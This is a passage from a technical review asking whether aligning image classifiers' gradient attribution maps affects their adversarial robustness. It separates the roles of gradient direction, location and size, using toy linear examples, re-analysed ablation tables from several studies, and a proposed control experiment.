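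The example does not show that training would produce classifier B. Gradient descent from zero weights would give each strong pixel 50 times the weight of each faint one, which is close to classifier A. Deep networks rely on fragile features much more readily, as their near-zero robust accuracy shows, but the example does not show how often they would still do so when trained with an alignment loss.

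### What direction alignment would detect

The obvious reply is that a better alignment loss would reject classifier B. The difference between the average images of the two classes is 1 at each strong pixel and 0.02 at each faint one. The cosine between this difference and each classifier's gradient is

- for A, 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.01²) = 0.9998
- for B, 0.01 / √(0.5² + 0.01²) = 0.02

The cosine loss of Ganz and colleagues, with class means as targets, would therefore be almost zero for A and 0.98 for B, and training on it would push B towards A. In the L2 norm, the distance to the boundary equals the object's length, 3.54, multiplied by the cosine, which gives 3.54 for A and 0.07 for B. Etmann and colleagues proved this equality for linear classifiers.

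Independence therefore cannot hold for every kind of alignment. It is plausible when a loss trains which parts of the input the network uses, but much less so when it trains the direction of the gradient. Experiments on direction are harder to interpret when they also train something else. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) describes a method by Noack and colleagues that penalises both the angle between an explanation and the loss gradient and the size of that gradient. The method improved robustness, but the smaller gradient alone could have caused the improvement.

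### Changes to the background and changes to the object

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* includes a theoretical argument against independence. Suppose that images x and x′ show the same object on different backgrounds, and let Δ be the difference between the backgrounds. The model's output then changes by at most

‖∇_bg f(x)‖ · ‖Δ‖ + (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

where ∇_bg f is the part of the input gradient that falls on the background, and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. Moving attribution off the background makes the first term smaller, and keeping the map stable makes the second smaller.

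The researchers also apply this bound to adversarial examples. However, the proof assumes that the object's pixels stay the same, and an attacker can change them. In the 100-pixel example, both classifiers ignore the background completely, so the bound correctly guarantees that changing the background can't affect either one. Classifier B still fails because the attack changes the object.

The argument does give a reason to expect location alignment to help when an object's surroundings change, and experiments support this. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, trained vision transformers on 1,500 ImageNet images so that the models' relevance maps fell on meaningful parts, such as a bird's wings and beak. Accuracy improved on five collections of unusual images, including sketches, artworks and objects in unfamiliar positions.

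Elisha and colleagues call this robustness, which could be confused with adversarial robustness. One of the five collections, ImageNet-A, consists of "natural adversarial examples", but these are unaltered photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, not images changed within a limit ε to fool a particular model. An alignment loss could improve accuracy on all five collections without affecting robust accuracy.

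### The 2026 ablation as a two-by-two test

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* includes an ablation, which removes parts of the training method to see what each contributes. The ablation produces all four networks that the two-by-two test requires. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks, starting from ImageNet weights, on eight datasets. Four come from VLCS, a benchmark that combines photo collections sharing five object categories. The other four come from Terra Incognita, which contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

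The alignment loss compares the network's Grad-CAM map with a reference map. The attack is ten-step PGD with ε = 0.02 (about 5/255). The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns are calculated from the other four.

| Dataset | Neither | Alignment only | Adversarial only | Both | Main effect of alignment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 46 | 3.61 | 4.35 | 42.82 | 42.40 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
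| SUN09 | 7.04 | 7.42 | 55.23 | 52.19 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| Location 43 | 16.37 | 18.89 | 49.60 | 48.34 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| VOC2007 | 12.96 | 17.22 | 47.59 | 45.18 | +0.9 | −6.7 |
| LabelMe | 4.24 | 11.32 | 55.66 | 55.66 | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Location 38 | 9.82 | 36.22 | 54.33 | 54.52 | +13.3 | −26.2 |

The results on Location 46 are close to what we would expect if alignment and robustness were independent. Alignment changed robust accuracy by less than one point, with or without adversarial training, while the main effect of adversarial training was almost 39 points. The results on SUN09 are similar, except that adding alignment to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by three points. On each of the six datasets in the table, the main effect of adversarial training was between 31 and 48 points.

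Adding alignment to an adversarially trained network made little difference in any row, with changes from −3.0 to +0.2 points. On Caltech101, another of the VLCS datasets, it raised robust accuracy from 97.34% to 98.23%, but at Location 100 it lowered robust accuracy by about seven points. The researchers interpret these comparisons as a slight trade-off and suggest that developers who don't need explanations can reasonably leave out the alignment loss.

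Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The two benchmarks together contain about 36,000 images, a fifth of them for testing, so the eight test sets average roughly 900 images each. With 900 images, the standard error is about 1.7 points for a robust accuracy near 50%, and about 2.4 points for the difference between two such networks. The three-point loss on SUN09 could easily be noise. The seven-point gain from alignment alone on LabelMe is too large to be noise, so even apart from Location 38, not all the results show zero effect.

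The near-zero result at Location 46 could also mean the attack was too strong for a small benefit to show, since the undefended network had only 3.61% accuracy. But the undefended network's accuracy was almost as low on LabelMe, where a gain was still measurable under the same attack.

### The exception at Location 38

At Location 38, alignment alone raised robust accuracy from 9.82% to 36.22%. That is well over half of what adversarial training achieved. If alignment caused the increase, it contradicts the view that interpretability and adversarial robustness are independent goals.

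Results for other training methods suggest a different cause. The researchers also tested six methods that do not compare the map with an outside reference, including the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, the IG-NORM stability penalty and SGDrop, which hides the most important pixels during training. At Location 38, all six raised robust accuracy, to between 20.18% and 41.93%. SGDrop reached 27.87%, although it discourages the network from concentrating on a few pixels. At Location 46, the same six scored between 3.09% and 3.83%.

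Almost any extra constraint on training therefore seems to help against this attack at Location 38, but almost none helps at Location 46. The gain at Location 38 may have little to do with where the attribution falls. Even so, a developer could not assume that adding an alignment loss would leave robustness unchanged on a new dataset.

### Whether the explanations improved

Independence is interesting only if the alignment loss improves the explanations, which the ablation measures with two scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class when the researchers remove the region the map ranks highest, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only that region, so lower is better. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

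| Dataset | Neither | Alignment only | Adversarial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 46 | 43.43 / 15.02 | 49.52 / 8.84 | 37.73 / 33.12 | 58.44 / 52.12 |
| SUN09 | 18.63 / 27.16 | 19.90 / 25.62 | 23.49 / 25.22 | 16.40 / 34.19 |
| Location 43 | 56.44 / 38.42 | 67.58 / 35.64 | 60.45 / 41.92 | 57.02 / 65.51 |
| VOC2007 | 18.47 / 18.77 | 19.21 / 15.15 | 24.81 / 19.29 | 25.70 / 29.64 |
| LabelMe | 13.97 / 12.78 | 14.02 / 14.82 | 26.28 / 8.23 | 19.71 / 13.76 |
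| Location 38 | 54.86 / 23.59 | 63.70 / 20.10 | 63.49 / 30.81 | 62.75 / 26.25 |

In networks without adversarial training, alignment raised comprehensiveness on all six datasets, though only by 0.05 on LabelMe, and improved sufficiency on five. Clean accuracy also rose on all six, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. Location 46 gives the clearest support for the view that interpretability and robustness are independent, because both explanation scores improved there while robust accuracy hardly changed.

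The results for adversarially trained networks are much less favourable. Adding alignment lowered comprehensiveness on four of the six datasets and worsened sufficiency on five. At Location 46, comprehensiveness rose by almost 21 points, an improvement the researchers emphasise, but sufficiency worsened by 19. The steady robust accuracy in these comparisons is weak evidence that better explanations leave robustness unchanged, because the explanations often did not improve.

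### Three flaws in the ablation

Moving from "neither" to "alignment only" seems to add a mixup regulariser as well as alignment. This regulariser, part of the full method, blends two training images of the same class and requires the network to classify the blend correctly and produce a suitably blended map. According to the paper's text, all four networks keep it. But the results for "neither" are identical to those of the paper's baseline network, which was trained on the classification loss alone. At Location 46 and on SUN09, the simplest explanation is that both additions had little effect, although opposite effects could have cancelled out. At Location 38, mixup could account for some or all of the gain.

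The "adversarial only" network has a different problem, which is that its adversarial term also penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map under attack. Boopathy and colleagues found that this kind of training makes networks robust even without a separate adversarial loss. So the last step of the test measures what alignment adds to a combination of adversarial and stability training. If alignment normally helps by steadying the map, the stability term may already have provided that benefit.

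The most serious flaw is the reference map, which is a greyscale copy of the image. It is the same whatever the class, and it marks bright areas whether or not they matter. If a black dog stands in front of a white wall, training with this map pushes the network to attribute its answer to the wall. The researchers chose it to avoid human annotation, reasoning that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects.

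Some of the same researchers have shown that the quality of the reference matters. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared masks from two sources. One was a general segmentation model, which sometimes outlined a dog's surroundings instead of the dog. The other was a second network that had learned to produce masks for the classification task. When they blurred everything outside the mask, all five classifiers they tested were more accurate with the learned masks.

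The 2026 paper also tests human-labelled references. For a network trained on one VLCS dataset and tested on others, these references raised accuracy from 46.59% to 56.80% on VOC2007 and from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09. Those figures are for unaltered images, so they don't measure robust accuracy. A good reference could affect robust accuracy quite differently from a greyscale one, which had almost no effect.

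### One training method, two opposite results

Two studies tested saliency-guided training, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021). For each training image x, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel.
2. Replace a fixed share k of the pixels, those with the smallest gradients, with random values. Call the result x̃.
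3. Train the network to classify x correctly and to give nearly the same output for x̃.

The loss is

L_total = L_class(x) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Ismail and colleagues found that most gradient values in the resulting maps were close to zero and a few stood out clearly, which made the maps look less noisy.

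This is only loosely an alignment loss, because it has no outside reference and so sharpens the map around whatever the network already relies on. It also resembles training on noisy images, since the network must give the same output when random values replace part of the image. Either property could affect robustness, whether or not people find the map relevant.

Karkehabadi used saliency-guided training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing half of the pixels. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.3% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 82.8% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10, but the saliency-guided networks did worse than ordinary ones under both one-step and multi-step attacks. After looking at adversarial images, Karkehabadi suggests that concentrating the gradient on the object also concentrates the attack there, but did not test this by varying how concentrated the gradient was.

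Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found instead that saliency-guided training improved robustness. Under a one-step attack on MNIST with ε = 0.25, an ordinary network had 27.88% accuracy, while a saliency-guided network had 51.79% with k = 0.3 and 44.29% with k = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, saliency-guided training raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points under a one-step attack with ε = 0.025. These figures are averages over five tests.

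Guesmi and colleagues contrast their result with the view that interpretability and robustness are "not inherently linked", which they attribute to a 2024 paper by Karkehabadi and others. Guesmi and colleagues also combined saliency-guided and adversarial training. Their combined method creates an adversarial example, masks its low-gradient pixels, and trains the network to bring its output for the masked image closer to its output for the clean one.

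| MNIST, PGD with ε = 0.2 | No saliency-guided training | Saliency-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 16.36% | 49.08% |
| Adversarial training | 8.33% | 55.69% |

Treated as a two-by-two test, this gives main effects of +40.0 points for saliency-guided training and −0.7 for adversarial training, with an interaction of +14.6. The −0.7 is suspect because adversarial training should not leave a network easier to attack than no defence at all. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Boopathy and colleagues kept most of its accuracy at a larger limit. The baseline here was trained on a one-step attack and evidently failed to learn a defence against a multi-step one, so the interaction is weak evidence about properly executed adversarial training. The 33-point gain from saliency-guided training alone does not depend on that baseline.

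The two studies used different networks on MNIST and different optimisers on both datasets. The share of masked pixels, k, cannot fully explain their disagreement, because both included MNIST runs with k = 0.5.

The rule for linear classifiers shows how the same method could have opposite effects. Suppose a classifier has weights of 3 and 1 on two pixels, and saliency-guided training reduces the smaller weight to zero. The effect on the L∞ distance depends on the image:

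| Signal at the two pixels | Distance with weights (3, 1) | Distance with weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 0.775 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Ignoring the second pixel helps when its signal is fainter than the first pixel's and hurts when its signal is stronger. The maps become equally sparse in both cases. Neither study measured signal strength in this way, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, the average effect over many datasets could be near zero even though the effect on each one is large.

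*Explainability-Guided Defense* also masks pixels, choosing those that LIME identifies as misleading or unstable. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an image. The training also includes a gradient penalty and adversarial examples. The resulting networks were more robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but because the training combined all three techniques, the result does not show how much the masking contributed.

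### Correlations across 144 models

The largest relevant study, by Hoak and colleagues, compares 144 existing models, up from 118 in their earlier analysis, using 105 benchmarks from a library called Brain-Score. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and others compare its answers with human behaviour. A third group, which the researchers call engineering benchmarks, measures accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images. They then attacked every model with AutoAttack on ImageNet at three small L∞ limits.

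The table shows the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each group's average score explained.

| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at the largest limit, possibly because more models score close to zero under a stronger attack, which leaves less variation to explain. The highest figure in each row is also lower than in the analysis of 118 models, where engineering benchmarks explained up to 27%, so the strength of the relationship depends partly on which models the library contains.

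The averages also hide differences between benchmarks, since in every group some scores rose with robust accuracy and others fell. Robust models tended to process texture more as the primate visual system does, while models that could still recognise objects whose overall structure had been broken up tended to be less robust. With 105 benchmarks and three limits there are 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. But the strong results are concentrated among texture and shape benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

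The results may also depend on which models the study excluded. Hoak and colleagues left out seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not work properly on them. Earlier research had presented these models as evidence that brain-like vision makes networks more robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the models' reported robustness was exaggerated, but the sample still lacks the models designed most directly to resemble the brain.

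Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero between alignment and robustness would not show that alignment has no effect. Suppose an alignment loss adds ten percentage points to the robust accuracy of any network. Developers use it on ten small networks that would otherwise score 10%, and not on ten large networks that score 20% without it. All twenty networks score 20%, so knowing which ones are aligned does not help to predict robustness. Yet training the small networks without the loss would halve their robust accuracy.

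Among the 144 models, differences in architecture or training could hide an effect of alignment in the same way. A network could also have brain-like activity even if its attribution map doesn't fall on the object.

The same caution applies to Hoak and colleagues' suggestion that developers could make models more robust by improving their scores on the benchmarks that did predict robustness. Adversarial training might cause both the robustness and the more human-like use of texture and shape. If so, training directly for the texture score could raise it without making the network harder to attack.

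## Whether direction, location or size of the gradient matters

The four views disagree partly because the experiments behind them train different properties of the gradient. A cosine loss trains the gradient's direction, a location loss trains which pixels have large gradient values, and a norm penalty trains the gradient's size. Training one property usually changes the others, so a gain in robust accuracy does not by itself show which property produced it.

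### What a small attack can do

By the reasoning behind the fast gradient sign method, the most that a small attack can raise the loss under an L∞ limit of ε is about ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [L(x + δ) − L(x)] ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

With ε at 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.7 when the gradient is (3, −4) or (3, 4), but by only 0.07 when it is (0.3, −0.4). A cosine loss is the same for (3, −4) and (0.3, −0.4), although the rise differs tenfold. A location loss usually doesn't depend on the gradient's size either, or on its signs. By this bound alone, alignment could help only if it happened to shrink the gradient.

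Measured gradients are consistent with the bound. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the L1 norm of an ImageNet transformer's loss gradient averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 for images still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD and 76 for the rest.

The gradient's size matters only relative to the margin by which the correct class leads, as with changes in attribution maps. The gradient's direction affects how much margin a network gets from a gradient of a given size.

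### Why direction can still matter

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w has to separate two examples, x₁ and x₂, and its boundary lies midway between them. Let d = x₁ − x₂.

1. The score is f(x) = w · (x − m), where m is the midpoint.
2. Because x₁ − m is half of d, the score at x₁ is w · d / 2.
3. As in the derivation by Etmann and colleagues, the L2 distance from x₁ to the boundary is the score divided by ‖w‖, or w · d / (2‖w‖).
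4. Since w · d = ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ · cos(w, d), the length of w cancels:

distance = ½ · ‖d‖ · cos(w, d)

The table applies this to d = (6, 8), which has length 10. All three classifiers label both examples correctly.

| Direction of the weights | Cosine with d | L2 distance to the boundary | Gradient length needed for a score of 1 at x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.33 |
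| (4, −2.9) | 0.016 | 0.08 | 12.4 |

The last column relates the gradient's direction to its size. Training with a classification loss raises the score, and a badly aligned classifier needs a very long gradient to reach the same score as a well-aligned one. A cosine loss can therefore shrink the gradient even though it has no norm term. For the same reason, a norm penalty can turn the gradient towards d without using a reference.

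The best gradient direction depends on the threat model. Under an L∞ limit, the distance to the decision boundary is w · d / (2‖w‖₁). This distance is 3.57 for weights of (3, 4) but 4 for weights of (0, 1), which use only the input where the examples differ most. A cosine loss with d as its target therefore trains toward the best classifier for L2 attacks. This is consistent with Ganz and colleagues' explanation for their smaller gain against L∞ attacks.

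Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, measured the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by an angle. If the boundary passes close to the midpoint between the average images of the two classes, this is the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference of those averages. They showed that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images barely vary can bring the angle close to 90 degrees with almost no effect on accuracy.

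They also built a problem in which the tilt does not occur. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

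Keeping the gradient on the object does not by itself give this protection, because the signs can still be wrong. Suppose an object covers two pixels, d is (1, 1) there, and the background carries no signal. Weights of (1, 1) put the boundary at a distance of 0.71, while weights of (1, −0.9) put it at 0.04, although both keep all their attribution on the object. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran into the same problem when they aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with an image's edges, which left the signs unconstrained. A network can also be fragile when every sign is correct, as the example with strong and faint pixels showed.

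### Where the formula fails

A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so its direction at the two examples does not determine where the boundary is. If the score is f(a, b) = a − 100b² and the examples are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the gradient at both is (1, 0), which is parallel to d, and the boundary passes through their midpoint. The formula gives a distance of 1, but the score is zero at (1, 0.1), so the true distance from the first example to the boundary is about 0.1.

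*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) adapts the cosine to deep networks by measuring the gradient at random points on the line between two training images. Averaged over 6,400 pairs, the cosine was higher in networks with a thicker boundary, meaning a wider zone of uncertainty between classes. Sampling along the line is better than measuring the gradient only at the images, but the cosine would still equal 1 in the example above, where the score curves only away from the line.

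A recent argument for training only the gradient's direction has a similar gap. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the loss gradient with the input image, and does the same for the features in the network's first few layers. If the gradient and image are parallel, a change perpendicular to the image leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. The argument omits curvature. It also excludes changes along the image, on the grounds that they mostly rescale existing features, although the loss would rise fastest in that direction.

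On CIFAR-10, the method beat adversarial training by up to 15.2% under a multi-step attack. The argument cannot fully explain this result because it assumes a cosine of 1. In the first layer, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images but only about 0.5 on the test images, which Lin and colleagues used to measure robustness.

### Direction and size in one loss

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, made the most direct attempt to separate direction from size. Their loss has a term for each:

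L_total = L_class − λ_d · cos(g(x), I(x)) + λ_m · ‖g(x)‖₂

Here g(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score and I(x) is a target map. The main targets were either the plain gradients of a network trained with L2 adversarial training or that network's SmoothGrad maps, made from 50 noisy copies of each image. The researchers then set SmoothGrad values to zero if they were within one standard deviation of the map's mean.

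For comparison, they also used targets from an ordinary network and robust SmoothGrad maps with randomly shuffled pixels, which keep a map's values but lose its pattern. Another baseline had no target and penalised the size of the gradients for all classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 40 steps of PGD for every attack.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, L∞ 0.2 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, L2 80/255 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 |
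|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Size penalty, no target | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 59.0 | 32.3 |
| Shuffled robust SmoothGrad | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary network's gradients | 98.1 | 50.2 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad | 98.0 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 53.8 | 28.0 |
| Robust network's gradients | 98.1 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
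| Robust network's SmoothGrad | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 63.7 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial (source of the robust targets) | 99.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 59.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy under attack did not require a meaningful target. Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the shuffled maps raised accuracy by 46 points, and the intact maps added about 6 more. The shuffled maps therefore produced 89% of the total gain, compared with 78% on MNIST and 62% under the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Noack and colleagues attribute the shuffled maps' gain to the smaller gradient. The intact pattern added the remaining 6 to 17 points, and on CIFAR-10 it did so at the same clean accuracy.

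In another experiment on MNIST, they shuffled between 10% and 100% of each target's pixels and trained three networks at each level. More shuffling lowered robust accuracy, even though it also made the gradients smaller. The penalty without a target also produced smaller gradients but less robustness than the full method. They conclude that gradient size cannot fully explain the robustness.

The half-distance formula suggests why. A badly aligned gradient gives a smaller margin than a well-aligned one of the same length, so a network can have both a smaller gradient and a closer boundary. The raw norms cannot test this explanation, but dividing the margin by the gradient norm would have.

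### The problem of the robust teacher

How much the intact maps helped depended on which network produced them. Intact maps from an ordinary network did worse than shuffled maps from a robust one on CIFAR-10, and about as well or slightly worse on MNIST. The students may therefore have become more robust by copying an adversarially trained teacher, as in Chan and colleagues' experiments, rather than because the maps were readable. However, Noack and colleagues tuned λ_d and λ_m for the robust network's plain gradients and reused those values for the other targets, which could have put the ordinary network's maps at a disadvantage.

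They reply that the method does more than copy the teacher. SmoothGrad maps look clearer than plain gradients from the same teacher, and training on them usually worked better. On MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.25, the SmoothGrad student kept 41.2% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for its teacher.

This reply has two weaknesses. A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed version of the teacher, so the student may have learned from a more robust network than the one in the comparison. SmoothGrad's advantage also disappeared under L2 attacks when the CIFAR-10 teacher had trained on larger perturbations, with plain gradients giving 63.7% and SmoothGrad 62.6%.

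The experiment is good evidence that the target's pattern matters, but not that its readability matters. The tables also don't include a network trained on the direction term alone.

### Shrinking the gradient without a target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested size on its own at a much larger scale. Apart from a rescaling of the pixel values, their penalty is the first-order bound itself:

L_total = 0.8 · L_class + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ₓL_class‖₁

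They trained an ImageNet transformer on clean images only, with ε at 4/255, and attacked it with AutoAttack. For comparison, the table includes their edge-aligned network, whose loss had no norm penalty.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | – | – | 35.0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
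| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The norm penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch. It did far better than the loss that trained only the gradient's direction. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was higher.

Earlier studies had found such penalties much less effective. The paper traces this to ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so gradient descent has difficulty reducing a penalty on the slope. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 using ReLU reached only 6.8% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function, raised this to 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. A weak result from a norm penalty on a ReLU network may therefore reflect failed optimisation.

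The norm penalty changes the gradient's location as well as its size, however. In the ordinary transformer, the gradient tended to be smaller at the image's edges, with a correlation of −0.45. After training with the penalty, it tended to be larger there, with a correlation of +0.56, the same as after adversarial training.

Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient penalties improve the gradient's direction, and they give a simple explanation for linear models. Penalising the size of the weights keeps them within the span of the training images, because any component outside that span increases the penalty without helping to classify those images. Removing this component, which an attacker could use, both shortens the gradient and improves its direction.

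Copying a property of a robust model's gradients does not always improve robustness. The adversarially trained transformer had unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, but when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on that channel, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.7% to 51.4%. The small green gradients may have been a by-product of adversarial training, and a readable gradient map could be one too.

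### What the size at the image leaves out

The gap between the network trained with the penalty and the adversarially trained one grew from 0.4 points at ε = 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. On clean images, the loss gradients of both robust transformers had an average L2 length of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary one. But along the path of an attack, the network trained with the penalty had a faster-growing gradient and a more sharply curving loss than the adversarially trained one. A small gradient at the image is therefore enough to resist very small changes, but resisting larger ones also requires the gradient to stay small near the image.

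*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar limit for another method. The method estimates the directions in which a network is most sensitive and trains the network to respond less to changes along them, without searching for adversarial examples or differentiating with respect to the input. It works for small perturbations and takes as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD, but multi-step adversarial training is substantially better for large perturbations.

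### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training also penalises the gradient, though less visibly. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, derive the connection for attackers of many kinds. Suppose an attacker pays a cost h(δ) for each change and chooses δ to maximise the loss minus the cost. If the loss is roughly linear near x, then

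max over δ of [L(x + δ) − h(δ)] ≈ L(x) + h*(∇ₓL)

where h*(g) is the largest value of δ · g − h(δ), known as the Fenchel conjugate of h. For a single pixel with a gradient of 2 and a cost of 2.5δ², the best change is 0.4. It raises the loss by 0.8 and costs 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4.

Each limit on the attacker thus corresponds to a penalty on the gradient g:

| Attacker's limit or cost | Equivalent penalty | Expected effect on the map |
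|---|---|---|
| Each pixel may change by at most ε | ε · ‖g‖₁ | A few pixels stand out |
| Each patch may change by at most ε in L2 norm | ε times the sum of the patches' L2 lengths | A few whole patches stand out |
| Changes up to ε₁ are free, and larger ones cost more and more | ε₁ · ‖g‖₁ + ε₂ · ‖g‖₂² | Sparse but more stable |
| Changes are cheaper at pixels with a larger weight Wᵢ | ε · Σᵢ Wᵢ² gᵢ² | Attribution leaves the cheap pixels |

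The last row shows that some location losses are a form of robust training. If W is large on the background, the penalty shrinks the gradient there, as does training against an attacker who can easily alter the background. The loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used on irrelevant pixels works this way. A loss on the share of attribution inside a box does not, because scaling up the whole attribution map leaves that share unchanged.

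Gong, Dou and Farnia used the weighted version to align a bird classifier with maps of where experts looked. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the classifier's map and the experts' map rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The best alignment required reversing the perturbation at the important pixels as well as shrinking the gradient elsewhere. The duality does not cover this reversal. They tested robustness by attacking the maps, not the classifier's predictions, so their results do not show whether this kind of training makes predictions harder to change.

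The equivalence holds only for small perturbations. If the gradient changes by at most κ per unit of L2 distance, the linear approximation can be wrong by up to κr²/2 for a perturbation of L2 length r. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, so the error can reach about 1.5κ. Optimisation also matters. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training gave sparse, structured maps, but adding the equivalent penalty directly to the loss did not.

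The duality may also explain why alignment adds little to adversarial training. If an alignment loss works mainly by shrinking the gradient, adversarial training already produces most of that reduction, so the two will look like partial substitutes in the two-by-two test.

### Everything a network accepts as a cat

Direction, location and size all describe the gradient at particular images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead consider every input that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between this set and the images that a person would put in the class, not a poor attribution map.

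To sample the set, they start from random noise and change it along the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the variances λⱼ along their principal directions:

dimension = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

This measure of dimension equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The mismatch is called "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. CLIP had a similar mismatch, even for a prompt of meaningless letters.

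The proposed link with adversarial examples is that a set that fills nearly all of the input space lies close to every image. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. The earlier score a − 100b² illustrates in two variables how a boundary can run close to an example even though the gradient there looks ideal.

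Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and a few of their samples were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the set for every class had well over 1,000 dimensions and the samples looked like noise. A network can evidently be moderately robust without having human-like concepts in this sense.

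Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust until these dimensions fall, but their evidence is a correlation, and nobody had trained networks to reduce the dimensions. The measurement may also exaggerate the pattern. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident in the images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes many images they would assign to the class. And a sample from a fragile network needs to move only slightly from its starting point, so it remains mostly noise, which varies in almost every direction.

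### A control experiment

A researcher could separate the effects of direction, location and size by training five versions of one network with the same average gradient size. The gradient should be that of the gap between the top two class scores, because that gap determines the network's answer. The reference should be the difference between the average images of those two classes, so that it contains no information from a robust teacher network.

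| Network | Target for the gradient |
|---|---|
| Size only | None |
| Direction | The difference, signs included |
| Location | The absolute values of the difference, with signs left free |
| Wrong signs | The difference with a fixed, random quarter of its signs reversed |
| Shuffled | The difference with its pixels in a fixed, random order |

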